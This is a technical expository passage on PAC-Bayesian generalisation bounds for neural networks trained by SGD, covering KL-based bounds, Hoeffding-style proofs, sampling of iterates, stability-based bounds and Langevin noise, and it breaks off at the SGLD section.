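# PAC-Bayesian generalisation bounds for neural networks trained by SGD, and how they change with width and learning rate

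## What a PAC-Bayes bound says about a network trained by SGD

A PAC-Bayes bound is an upper limit on the error that a randomly drawn predictor will make on new data. Computing it requires the training data but no separate test set. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a phrase that goes back to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. It means that the limit holds with a high probability, fixed in advance. "Bayes" refers to the terms *prior* and *posterior*, which the theory took from Bayesian statistics but uses more loosely. John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson opened the subject in 1997, and David McAllester proved the first such bounds soon afterwards. The theory became much more popular after Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained informative limits for networks with far more weights than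 training examples.

### Training, test error and the gap between them

A neural network for classification takes an input, such as an image, and returns a label. Its behaviour depends on d adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which training sets using n labelled examples. The theory assumes that these examples and all future ones come independently from one unknown distribution.

The training error is the fraction of the n training examples that the network mislabels. The error on new data is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example. Experimenters can't observe this probability directly, so they estimate it by the test error, the fraction the network mislabels among examples not used in training. The generalisation gap is the error on new data minus the training error.

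The usual training method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). It starts from random weights w₀. At step t it takes a batch of B examples, computes the gradient gₜ of the average loss on that batch, and moves the weights against it:

vₜ₊₁ = μvₜ − ηgₜ

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + vₜ₊₁

The learning rate η sets the size of the move. The momentum μ, with 0 ≤ μ < 1, sets how much of the previous move carries over; with μ = 0 the rule is plain SGD. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) point out in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* that the error rate is piecewise constant in the weights, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists. SGD therefore uses a smooth substitute as its loss, usually cross-entropy, while the bounds below mostly concern the error rate.

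An iterate is the set of weights after a given step, and the training trajectory is the sequence w₀, w₁, …, w_T over T steps. Width is the number of units in a hidden layer, or of channels in a convolutional layer. Doubling the width of every hidden layer roughly quadruples the number of weights between hidden layers, so d grows quickly with width.

### Why counting weights does not explain test error

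If a network is fixed before anyone sees the data, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true error exceeds its average error on n training examples by at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, this is half a percentage point. The bound does not apply to a network trained by SGD, because SGD chooses the weights to fit those same n examples. The classical remedy is a bound that holds simultaneously for every network training could have produced. If there are M such networks, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(M/δ), and ln M grows in proportion to the number of weights.

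Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, works through an example of a network with 100 hidden units, inputs of 10,000 pixels, weights restricted to +1 and −1, and 10,000 training images. There are 2 to the power 1,000,100 such networks. Alquier prints an error limit of 13.58, but the formula gives about 5.9 with these numbers. Both figures are useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. A limit is called vacuous if it is no better than what guessing guarantees, so for two balanced classes any limit above 0.5 is vacuous. Limits can also be vacuous for networks with real-valued weights. Some limits are based on the VC dimension, a standard measure of how many examples a class of predictors can label in every possible way. Dziugaite and Roy note that on MNIST, a set of 60,000 small images of handwritten digits, these limits become vacuous with as few as 72 units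 in the first layer.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether SGD on real images ever uses the capacity that the count allows for. They replaced the training labels with random ones and kept the network, the optimiser and its settings the same. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 (50,000 training images in ten classes, so guessing scores 10%) without data augmentation or weight decay. All four networks reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels.

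| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

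The Inception network has a generalisation gap of about 14 percentage points on true labels and 90 on random ones. Any bound that depends only on the architecture must allow for the 90-point gap, so it cannot explain the 14-point one. Parameter count also fails to rank the four networks by their gaps on true labels, though the largest network has one of the widest. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights, where d is the input dimension, can reproduce any labelling of n examples.

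*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) gives the classical reasoning about the random-label experiment. If the networks SGD can reach formed a simple class, the gap between training and test error would be small for every labelling, so the unavoidable high test error on random labels would come with high training error. Training error is not high, but this shows only that the class is not simple. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the experiment as evidence against explanations that use only the architecture, and lists what an informative bound might add, such as margins, norms, compression or a prior. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, denies that the result called for any rethinking. Wilson shows that a Gaussian process, a much older type of model, can fit noisy CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and still generalise reasonably well, and argues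 that PAC-Bayes theory could already handle such cases because it considers which predictors are likely, not how many are possible.

### Prior, posterior and the theorem

A bound that Wilson states for a countable list of networks shows how likelihood can replace counting. Before looking at the data, assign each network h a probability P(h), with the probabilities summing to 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network on the list has a gap of at most √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)). If P is uniform over M networks, ln(1/P(h)) equals ln M and the bound reduces to the earlier limit. If P is not uniform, the networks it favours get a small limit however long the list is. A poor choice of P makes the limit loose, but the bound still holds.

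The *prior* P is a distribution over weights, chosen without looking at the data on which the bound is computed. Because weights are real numbers, a continuous P gives every single setting of them probability zero. PAC-Bayes theory therefore applies its bound to a *stochastic predictor*, a network whose weights are drawn afresh from a distribution Q each time it is used. Q is the *posterior*, the distribution over weights that training produces, and might be a Gaussian around the last iterate. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues warn against treating P and Q as a Bayesian prior and posterior, since P is a reference point, Q can be any distribution, and no likelihood has to connect them.

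The order in which P and Q are chosen matters more than their names. In the lecture slides *Studying generalization in deep learning via PAC-Bayes* (Džiugaite, 2019), the data distribution is fixed first, then the analyst chooses P, the sample is drawn, and the analyst chooses Q. P may therefore depend on the data distribution but not on the sample. The best P on average is the mean of Q over all possible training sets, but this is of little practical help because the analyst has only one training set.

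The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far Q has moved from P:

KL(Q‖P) = average over w drawn from Q of ln(q(w)/p(w))

Here q and p are the densities of Q and P, and the divergence is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. The divergence is zero only when Q equals P. It is infinite if Q assigns positive probability to a set that has zero probability under P, which happens when P is continuous and Q is concentrated on a single setting of the weights.

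Write r(Q) for the average training error of networks drawn from Q, and R(Q) for their average error on new data. The theorem holds for any loss between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the n examples, for all Q at once,

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)]

The theorem applies to SGD because it holds for all Q at once, so training may choose Q by any rule after seeing the data. *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (Maurer, 2004) proved the bound with the term ln(2√n/δ) for n ≥ 8, which halved the logarithmic dependence on n in earlier versions.

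With n = 60,000, KL = 5,000 nats and δ = 0.05, ln(2√n/δ) is about 9.2, the fraction is 5,009.2/120,000 = 0.0417, and its square root is 0.204. The bound therefore allows a gap of about 20 percentage points. Nearly all of that comes from the KL divergence; tightening δ from 0.05 to 0.0001 moves the result only from 0.2043 to 0.2044. Even with no training error, the bound reaches 0.5 when KL is about 30,000 nats, which is only 0.03 nats per weight for a network of a million weights.

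A sharper version replaces the difference between the two error rates by their relative entropy, which is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities q and p:

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

With the same probability, and again for all Q at once,

kl(r(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n

The limit on R(Q) is the largest p that satisfies this inequality. It has no simple formula, but a few steps of Newton's method will find it. The square-root form follows from this one through the inequality kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p − q)², which is very loose when the training error is close to zero. In the worked example with zero training error, the sharper form limits the error to 0.080 instead of 0.204. With 2% training error the limits are 0.134 and 0.224, and with 30% both are about 0.50. At zero training error the sharper limit shrinks as 1/n, while the square-root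 form shrinks only as 1/√n. Alquier stresses how much this matters for deep networks, which usually classify their training data perfectly.

The same inequality forces the KL divergence to be large when a network fits random labels. On CIFAR-10 with purely random labels, every predictor has an error of 0.9 on new data. If Q has zero training error, the theorem can hold only if KL(Q‖P) is at least about 115,000 nats, whatever the prior. This is 50,000 times ln 10, less a few nats, which is the information in the labels that the network has memorised. The KL divergence can differ between true and random labels even though the architecture is the same. A random-label control, meaning the same training run on shuffled labels, is therefore a natural check on any computed bound, because a valid bound must not be low in that case.

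### The KL divergence between two Gaussians

To get a number, one needs distributions whose KL divergence has a formula, and almost everyone uses Gaussians. Let P be centred at w₀ with variance σ² for every weight, and let Q be centred at the trained weights w with variance s². Then

KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²) + (d/2)·[s²/σ² − 1 + ln(σ²/s²)]

The term ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²) measures the squared distance that training moved the weights, relative to the prior's spread. The prior P can be centred at the random initial weights because they do not depend on the data, and this usually makes the distance much shorter than centring P at zero. Inside the brackets, s²/σ² penalises a posterior wider than the prior, and the logarithm penalises a narrower one, growing without limit as s goes to zero. The −1 makes the bracket zero when s = σ. If the variances differ between weights, the total is the sum of the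 same expression over the individual weights.

The factor d can make the bound too loose to be useful. For a million weights and a posterior one tenth as wide as the prior, the bracket contributes 1.8 nats per weight, or 1.8 million nats in all, and with n = 60,000 the allowed gap is 3.9. Setting s = σ makes the bracket zero and leaves only the distance term, so a move of length 100σ contributes 5,000 nats. But a random draw from Q then typically lands 1,000σ from the trained weights, ten times as far as training moved them. The bound is good only if the network still classifies the training images correctly under noise of that size.

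Dziugaite and Roy built their approach on the hypothesis that SGD finds good solutions only if they are surrounded by a large volume of solutions that are nearly as good, which is the idea of a flat minimum. According to Dziugaite, a statement about the SGD network itself requires a Q tightly concentrated around its weights. The KL divergence is then small only if the prior has enough mass in the same region, which is hard to arrange without knowing the data.

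The theorem bounds the average error of the stochastic predictor, not the error of the single network at the centre of Q, which is the one people normally use. Alquier gives a variant for one random draw from Q, in which the logarithm of the density ratio at the drawn weights replaces its average. For the centre, Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, identify the exact extra term. It depends on the difference between the loss at the centre and the average loss under Q, and equals this difference on new data minus the same difference on the training data. They bound the term for smooth losses and smooth networks, using quantities that depend on how flat the network's outputs are around the centre.

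### The bound, its tightness and the test error

Discussions of these results often confuse the value of the bound, the test error, and the tightness of the bound. The value is the number on the right-hand side of the theorem, and the test error is measured on held-out images. Tightness is how close the two are, and the comparison is fair only if the test error is that of the stochastic predictor the bound applies to.

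A higher learning rate could lower and tighten the bound while making the predictor worse. In an invented example, a run at one learning rate ends with a bound of 0.22 and a test error of 0.03, and a run at a higher learning rate ends with 0.18 and 0.05. The bound is lower and its gap to the test error has shrunk from 0.19 to 0.13, but the test error has risen. The Gaussian formula shows how this could happen, because the learning rate can affect two of its terms in ways that don't have to follow the test error. A higher learning rate can carry the weights further from w₀, which raises the distance term, and it can also lead SGD to a flatter region where a wider Q does no harm, which lowers the bracket.

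Experiments show a similar separation between complexity measures and test error. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on the clothing images of FashionMNIST and tracked the path norm, a complexity measure that sums products of weights along the network's paths. With the Adam optimiser, a relative of SGD, lowering the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the path norm from around 0.1 to between 100,000 and a million, but barely changed the test error.

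The PAC-Bayes measure that Zhang and Louis computed from the trained weights was much less sensitive to the optimiser than the path norm, which is not a PAC-Bayes quantity. Switching from Adam to SGD with momentum raised the overall level of the PAC-Bayes measure only slightly. However, with architecture and settings fixed, it took nearly the same values on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although the test errors on the three datasets differ widely and fall at different rates as n grows. Stability across optimisers is therefore weak evidence that a measure tracks generalisation.

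## How Hoeffding's inequality gives the bound, and what sampling iterates adds

Hoeffding's inequality (1963) limits how far the average of independent, bounded random quantities can differ from its expected value. In a PAC-Bayes proof, these quantities are the losses of one fixed network on the n training examples. The inequality also applies to networks sampled from a posterior and, in an extended form, to the successive iterates of a training run. Not all of the resulting bounds limit the error on new data, although their formulas look alike.

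### The proof for losses between 0 and 1

Alquier proves a PAC-Bayes bound that goes back to the statistician Olivier Catoni. The proof starts with one network w, fixed before anyone sees the data, whose training error is r(w) and whose error on new data is R(w). For any number λ > 0, Hoeffding's lemma, the exponential form of the inequality, gives

average over training sets of exp(λ[R(w) − r(w)]) ≤ exp(λ²/(8n))

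The constant 8 arises because a quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4. For a single example, the logarithm of the average of exp(t[R(w) − loss]) is zero and has zero slope at t = 0. Its second derivative in t is the variance of the loss under a reweighted distribution, which is at most 1/4, so the logarithm is at most t²/8. Setting t = λ/n and adding up n independent examples gives λ²/(8n).

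This is enough to bound the gap for a network that does not depend on the data. Markov's inequality says that a non-negative quantity with average A exceeds c with probability at most A/c. Applied to exp(λ(R(w) − r(w))), it shows that the gap R(w) − r(w) exceeds s with probability at most exp(λ²/(8n) − λs). This is smallest at λ = 4ns, where it equals exp(−2ns²). Setting that equal to δ gives the earlier limit, s = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

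To cover networks that training chooses, the proof next averages both sides over the prior P. Because P does not depend on the training set, the two averages can change places:

average over training sets of [average over w from P of exp(λ[R(w) − r(w)])] ≤ exp(λ²/(8n))

This step requires a prior P chosen without the data, because Hoeffding's lemma would no longer apply to each w separately if P varied with the training set.

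The change-of-measure inequality then moves from P to Q. For any bounded function h of the weights and any distribution Q,

average over Q of h(w) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(average over P of exp(h(w)))

The proof takes two lines. Let P_h be the distribution with density proportional to p(w)exp(h(w)). Writing out the definition shows that KL(Q‖P_h) equals KL(Q‖P), minus the average of h over Q, plus the logarithm on the right. A KL divergence is never negative, and rearranging gives the inequality. With h(w) = λ[R(w) − r(w)] it becomes

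λ[R(Q) − r(Q)] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(average over P of exp(λ[R(w) − r(w)]))

The last term does not involve Q. By the previous step, the quantity inside its logarithm has an average of at most exp(λ²/(8n)) over training sets. Markov's inequality says that it exceeds exp(λ²/(8n))/δ with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q at once,

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + λ/(8n) + [KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)]/λ

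With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, the bound holds for every Q at once, including the Q that SGD produces. Using Jensen's inequality instead of Markov's gives a bound that holds on average over training sets and has no ln(1/δ) term.

For a given λ, the right-hand side is smallest when Q is the Gibbs posterior, whose density is proportional to p(w)exp(−λr(w)). SGD does not usually produce this distribution, but the bound does not require it. With SGD, λ affects only the bound. Alquier points out that λ matters more when Q is the Gibbs posterior, because a bad λ then makes the predictor worse as well as the bound.

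This proof doesn't cover cross-entropy, the usual training loss for SGD, because cross-entropy has no upper limit. Lemire Paquin and colleagues keep the argument but give each network its own loss range. Suppose the outputs of network w never exceed a_w in size, and the loss changes at most ℓ times as fast as the outputs. Hoeffding's lemma then gives the bound exp(λ²ℓ²a_w²/(2n)) for that network, and the average of this bound over the prior replaces exp(λ²/(8n)). That average must be finite, which limits how large λ can be for linear predictors with a Gaussian prior.

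### The price of choosing λ

A larger λ raises the term λ/(8n) and lowers the term with the KL divergence. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, at λ = √(8n[KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)]), where it equals √([KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)]/(2n)). But the proof holds only for a λ fixed before seeing the training data, and this λ depends on the data through the KL divergence.

For each λ, the bound fails on a set of training sets with total probability at most δ, and this set differs between values of λ. If λ is chosen after seeing the data, the training set could fall in any of these sets, and the proof does not limit the combined probability of infinitely many of them. In *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2023) find that published proofs by Guedj and Pujol and by Hellström and Durisi, which extended the square-root bound to a class of unbounded losses, contain the mistake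 of choosing λ this way. Hellström and Durisi later corrected their proof using a different method.

The usual remedy is to fix a finite grid of values for λ and apply a union bound. If the grid has k values and the bound for each fails with probability at most δ/k, all k bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. We can then use the best value on the grid, but ln(1/δ) becomes ln(k/δ). The table shows how much this loosens the bound for n = 60,000, KL = 5,000 nats and δ = 0.05.

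| Choice of λ | Extra nats | Allowed gap |
|---|---|---|
| Best value, picked after seeing the data (not valid) | 0 | 0.2042 |
| Fixed in advance at 15,500, which would suit a KL of 500 | 0 | 0.355 |
| Best of the 12 powers of e between 1 and n | 2.5 | 0.2083 |
| Best of the whole numbers from 1 to n | 11.0 | 0.2044 |
| Maurer's theorem, which has no λ | 6.2 | 0.2043 |

A bad guess for λ loosens the bound considerably, while choosing λ from a grid adds almost nothing to it. Alquier prefers a grid of powers of e because its penalty grows only as ln ln n, compared with ln n for a grid of whole numbers. When the KL divergence is in the thousands, however, the whole-number grid's penalty of 11 nats hardly matters, and that grid gives a tighter bound because it comes closer to the best λ. When the KL divergence exceeds about n/8, the best λ is larger than n, so the grid has to extend beyond n.

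### Where Hoeffding's lemma is too generous

Hoeffding's lemma allows for a variance of 1/4, which is right for a network that is wrong half the time. A network with 2% error has a variance of only about 0.02. In a later bound, Catoni replaced the lemma with a moment that takes the error rate into account. Write a = λ/n. The exponential function is convex, so for any loss between 0 and 1 the average of exp(−a·loss) is at most 1 − R(w)(1 − e^(−a)). The rest of the proof goes through as before and gives

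R(Q) ≤ [1 − exp(−a·r(Q) − (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n)] / (1 − e^(−a))

With zero training error and a large a, the worked example gives 1 − exp(−5,003/60,000), or 0.080, the same as the relative-entropy form. The relative-entropy form has the same proof except for the first step, which uses the fact that the average of exp(n·kl(r(w)‖R(w))) over training sets is at most 2√n. This produces the term ln(2√n/δ) in the standard theorem. The standard square-root bound therefore uses this step, not Hoeffding's lemma, although a direct proof using the lemma gives nearly the same number.

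Catoni's bound also requires λ to be fixed in advance. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues use the relative-entropy bound to derive a version that holds for all λ at once, which adds the same logarithmic term in n. From this version they derive a bound that is a weighted sum of the training error and the KL term. They show that it is equivalent to the relative-entropy bound, and it is easier to minimise during training.

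### Sampling networks to estimate the training error of Q

All these bounds contain r(Q), which has no formula for neural networks. A practical way to estimate it is to draw m networks independently from Q and average their training errors. Each error lies between 0 and 1, so by the two-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate differs from r(Q) by more than ε with probability at most 2exp(−2mε²). *Hoeffding's Inequality for Markov Chains under Generalized Concentrability Condition* (Chen, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) starts from this form.

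With m = 1,000 and 99% confidence, ε is √(ln(200)/2,000), or about 0.051. A PAC-Bayes bound requires only an upper limit on r(Q), so the one-sided version is enough, and it gives 0.048. Neither value depends on the width of the network or the number of training examples. Reducing ε to 0.01 takes about 26,500 draws. Testing each sampled network on a single randomly chosen training image saves most of the computing. The result is 0 or 1 and its expected value is still r(Q), so the same guarantee holds.

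When the training error is small, the relative-entropy form is again much sharper. If 1,000 sampled networks average 2% training error, Hoeffding's inequality bounds r(Q) by 0.068 and the relative-entropy form bounds it by about 0.037, both with 99% confidence. Because of this uncertainty, the limit on the error on new data in the worked example rises from 0.134, for a training error of exactly 2%, to about 0.166 for an estimated 2%. The two failure probabilities add up to 0.06.

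The same calculation works for checkpoints saved during a training run, even though each iterate depends on the one before it. Once the run is over, the training errors r(w₁), …, r(w_T) of the saved iterates are a fixed list of T numbers. If we draw m indices independently and uniformly from 1 to T, with replacement, the training errors at those indices are independent draws from this list, and each has the list's average as its expected value. With m = 1,000, the sample average therefore lies within 0.051 of the average over the whole list, with 99% confidence. This guarantee holds for any learning rate, batch size or momentum, but not for the last 1,000 iterates or for 1,000 consecutive iterates after a random starting point, because those indices are not independent.

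This guarantee covers only the training error of the trajectory. Suppose SGD trains on CIFAR-10 images with random labels until it fits them perfectly, and the analyst samples checkpoints from the end of the run. The estimated training error is zero, and the true average over those checkpoints is within 0.051 of zero, but their error on new data is 90%. Sampling more checkpoints would make the estimate of the training error more precise without changing the gap of 90 percentage points. The analyst also cannot put the uniform distribution over the checkpoints directly into the PAC-Bayes theorem, because its KL divergence from any continuous prior is infinite.

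### A single pass over the data

Concentration over successive iterates can bound the error on new data if SGD uses each example only once. With T = n steps and one example per step, the iterate w_t depends on the examples from earlier steps but not on the next example, z_t. We record the loss of w_t on z_t before the update. Given the earlier steps, w_t is fixed and z_t is a fresh draw from the data distribution, so the expected value of this loss is R(w_t).

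The differences R(w_t) − loss(w_t, z_t) are not independent, but each has an average of zero given the past. Such a sequence is a martingale difference sequence. Given the past, each difference also lies in an interval of length 1, so Hoeffding's lemma applies at every step and multiplies the exponential moment by at most exp(λ²/8). Over T steps the total is exp(Tλ²/8), and Markov's inequality finishes the proof as before. This is the Hoeffding–Azuma inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ,

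average of R(w_t) over t ≤ average of loss(w_t, z_t) over t + √(ln(1/δ)/(2T))

The left-hand side is the expected error of an iterate chosen uniformly at random from the run. With T = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.005. The inequality does not include a prior, a KL divergence or the number of weights. Converting step-by-step losses into a guarantee for one output is called online-to-batch conversion.

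The first term on the right is the average loss on examples that the network has not yet trained on, so it works like a test error measured during the run, not a training error. It includes the poor predictions from the start of the run. If the first 3,000 of 60,000 iterates are wrong half the time and the rest 5% of the time, the average is 7.25%. Deciding beforehand to use only the second half of the run avoids most of this early error and raises the added term to only 0.007.

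One pass with batches of B examples takes n/B steps, but each example is still new to the iterate evaluated on it, so the added term still depends on n. The learning rate, momentum and width affect the bound only through the losses recorded during the run. The bound also works for random labels. No network can predict a fresh random label better than chance, so on CIFAR-10 the recorded error would stay near 90%, and so would the bound.

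The argument fails once SGD reuses an example, because z_t has already influenced w_t and the expected loss of w_t on z_t is no longer R(w_t). If SGD draws each example at random, with replacement, from the n training examples, the expected loss given the past is the average over those n examples, r(w_t). The differences r(w_t) − loss(w_t, z_t) still form a martingale difference sequence, so the inequality still holds, but it now bounds the average training error. Bounding the average of R(w_t) would also require a bound on the average of R(w_t) − r(w_t), which is the generalisation gap. Image classifiers usually train for many passes, so online-to-batch conversion does not cover most of the networks in experiments on small image datasets.

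### A guarantee for extremely wide networks

*Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks* (Cao and Gu, 2019) uses online-to-batch conversion to prove a bound that does not grow with width. It studies fully connected binary classifiers with L layers, Gaussian initial weights and inputs scaled to length 1. SGD takes n steps, each on a fresh example, and outputs an iterate chosen uniformly at random.

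Online-to-batch conversion leaves open how large the recorded losses will be, and most of the proof deals with this. If a network is wide enough, SGD can fit the data while moving the weights only slightly. So close to their starting point, the network's output is almost a linear function of the weights. Cross-entropy is convex in the output, so the loss is almost convex in the weights. Standard results on convex optimisation then show that SGD's total recorded loss is not much larger than that of any fixed set of weights nearby. Cao and Gu compare SGD with a class of linearised networks, which consist of the network at initialisation plus a linear correction built from its gradients. A radius K limits the size of the correction. The expected error of the output is at most

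4 × (smallest average cross-entropy of a linearised network on the training data) + a constant × (LK/√n + √(ln(1/δ)/n))

The factor 4 converts cross-entropy into error rate. A larger K lets the linearised networks fit the data better but raises the second term. Cao and Gu also state the bound in terms of the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that measures how similar the gradients of a very wide network are for each pair of training inputs. This version of the bound is small if the kernel can easily represent how the labels vary, so it can differ between true and random labels on the same images.

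The theorem requires the width to be at least of order n⁷, ignoring factors that depend on K, L and δ. For n = 60,000 this is about 2.8 × 10³³ units per layer, far beyond any real network. The learning rate must also shrink in proportion to 1/width, but each step still changes the output by about the same amount at any width, because the output includes a factor of √width and its squared gradient grows with the width.

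Cao and Gu's result shows that a guarantee for SGD does not have to get worse as width grows. It does not predict how the test error changes between 100 and 1,000 units, for example, because neither network is wide enough for the theorem. Even for a wide enough network, the bound would be informative only if the linearised networks fitted the data well. Their average cross-entropy would have to be below 0.125 to keep the first term below 0.5, whereas guessing between two classes gives 0.69. Cao and Gu name a weaker width requirement and a bound for the last iterate as future work. They state the concentration term as √(2ln(1/δ)/n), or 0.010 at n = 60,000, which is twice the value from applying Hoeffding's lemma step by step.

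### Averages over a Markov chain

When SGD makes many passes with a constant learning rate, no momentum and a fresh random batch at each step, its iterates form a Markov chain, meaning that the distribution of the next iterate depends only on the current one. With momentum, the weights and the previous move together form such a chain. If the chain settles into a stationary distribution, versions of Hoeffding's inequality for Markov chains can bound the gap between the average training error over T consecutive iterates and its long-run value. The standard version does not apply because it assumes independent draws. The Markov chain versions all require the chain to mix, which means that the influence of its starting point gradually fades.

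Chen and colleagues bring several of these versions into one framework. They add up the chain's distances from its stationary distribution after each step, for the worst possible starting point. If the sum Γ is finite, a Hoeffding-type inequality holds. It replaces the range of the measured quantity with a larger number that grows with Γ, so slow mixing has the same effect as a smaller sample.

Fan and colleagues' version of Hoeffding's inequality, which Chen and colleagues reproduce, makes the effect of correlation between iterates easy to calculate. It assumes that the chain starts in its stationary distribution, and it uses a number ρ between 0 and 1 that describes how much correlation can carry over from one step to the next. T consecutive iterates then give the same bound as T(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent draws. If ρ is 0.999, 60,000 iterates are equivalent to about 30 independent draws,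 and the one-sided error at 95% confidence is 0.22, compared with 0.005 for 60,000 independent draws.

SGD may not satisfy the stronger mixing conditions. The oldest of these versions for general chains relies on Doeblin's condition, under which the chain has some minimum chance of reaching the same regions within a fixed number of steps, wherever it starts. Chen and colleagues discuss a simple chain that violates it. The state is a number between 0 and 1, and each step shifts its decimal digits one place to the right and puts a random digit in front. After ten steps, the first ten digits are random and the state is very close to uniformly distributed. But the later digits are still those of the starting number, so the state can take only 10¹⁰ values. The chain's distribution therefore never gets any closer to uniform when closeness is measured by the largest difference between the probabilities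 the two distributions give to the same event. SGD on a finite training set is similar because there are only finitely many possible batches, so any given weights can lead to only finitely many next iterates.

Chen and colleagues handle such chains by measuring how far probability has to move, so a distribution that puts its probability near the right place counts as close. This method requires a quantity that changes smoothly with the weights, such as a bounded smooth loss. It does not work for the error rate, which jumps whenever an image crosses a decision boundary.

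They apply their inequality to SGD under the assumption that the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, and that the weights stay in a bounded region. With a small enough learning rate, each step then brings any two runs that use the same batches closer together, so the chain mixes quickly. Neural networks with hidden layers do not satisfy this assumption, because a strongly convex loss has only one minimum, and swapping two hidden units gives different weights with the same loss. The number of steps in their guarantee also grows as d², and the guarantee concerns the average of the weights, not the error of the networks.

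Even if the chain mixes well, the average over iterates estimates a long-run training error. The training set stays the same throughout, so mixing adds no information about new data. Chen and colleagues derive a generalisation bound in a different setting, where the training examples form a Markov chain. Their proof applies the inequality to the trained parameters as if these had been fixed before the data arrived, a step that fails for SGD. A valid proof would need a union bound, a KL term or an argument that the trained parameters barely depend on any single example. Strong convexity might well supply that argument, but they do not give one.

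## Bounds that add up the information gained at each training step

From fixed initial weights, SGD can reach only finitely many final weight vectors, so its posterior Q has an infinite KL divergence from any continuous prior. Computers store weights with finite precision, however, so a discrete prior P is possible in principle. If P is uniform over all 32-bit values, the KL divergence for a single checkpoint is 32 ln 2, or 22.2 nats, per weight. With a million weights and n = 60,000, the square-root bound on the generalisation gap is then 13.6. An informative bound needs either randomness that spreads Q out or a prior that predicts fairly well where training will go.

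### A distribution over the order of the examples

SGD draws its training examples in a random order. *A PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Randomized Learning with Application to Stochastic Gradient Descent* (London, 2017) puts the prior and the posterior on that order instead of on the weights. If each of T steps uses one of n training examples, an order is a list of T indices between 1 and n. The prior is uniform over all such lists, and the posterior is the distribution from which training draws its list. Standard SGD with replacement also draws uniformly, so the divergence between posterior and prior is zero for any number of steps or weights.

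The bound must then account in some other way for the influence of the data on the weights. London uses algorithmic stability, which measures how much the result of training changes when one training example changes. Let κ be the average change in the loss on a training example when a fresh example takes its place in the training set. For uniform sampling and a loss between 0 and 1, the gap, averaged over orders, is with probability at least 1 − δ at most

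√[(2/n + 12κ)/δ]

With n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.068 if κ = 1/n but 0.99 if κ = 1/√n. The confidence level also matters much more than in the standard theorem. With κ = 1/n, lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the bound from 0.068 to 0.48.

A run that memorises random labels is not stable. On CIFAR-10, the trained network labels an image correctly if it was in the training set and is wrong 90% of the time otherwise. Measured on the error rate, κ is therefore about 0.9, and the bound is correctly vacuous, since a network cannot generalise from random labels.

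For neural networks, the difficulty is showing that κ is small on true labels. London adapts an earlier result for smooth non-convex losses, which requires the learning rate at step t to be at most η/t. If the loss has curvature at most M and T is proportional to n, κ is of order n^(−1/(Mη+1)). With Mη = 0.1 and all constants set to 1, the bound is about 0.11. But these steps are so small that, on a quadratic loss, 60,000 of them would leave 31% of the initial distance to the minimum in the direction of greatest curvature, and 99% in a direction with a hundredth of that curvature.

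London also proves a bound that depends on KL(Q‖P) and only logarithmically on 1/δ. This bound requires a second kind of stability, in which changing one index in the order barely changes the loss of the trained network. London proves this stability for strongly convex losses, which exclude networks with hidden layers, and knows of no proof without strong convexity.

Because these bounds hold for all Q at once, they also cover sampling rules that depend on the data. Using a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, London tested a rule that draws difficult examples more often. The rule reduced training error faster than uniform sampling, and with AdaGrad, a variant of SGD, it slightly improved test accuracy early in training. A more aggressive version fitted the training data even faster but had lower test accuracy. This agrees with the theory, in which the aggressiveness of the rule multiplies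 the limit on the KL divergence.

### Gaussian noise at every step

*Generalization Bounds of SGLD for Non-convex Learning* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2017) explains why stability is hard to guarantee on a non-convex loss. If an iterate lies close to a ridge between two minima, changing one training example can shift the ridge slightly and send the rest of the run to the other minimum. Gaussian noise reduces this sensitivity by making the original and altered training sets lead to each minimum with similar probabilities.

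Langevin training (SGLD) adds such noise deliberately:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηgₜ + √(2η/β)·εₜ

Here εₜ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers and β is the inverse temperature. Given wₜ, the next iterate is Gaussian with variance 2η/β for each weight, so a continuous prior can give a finite KL divergence.

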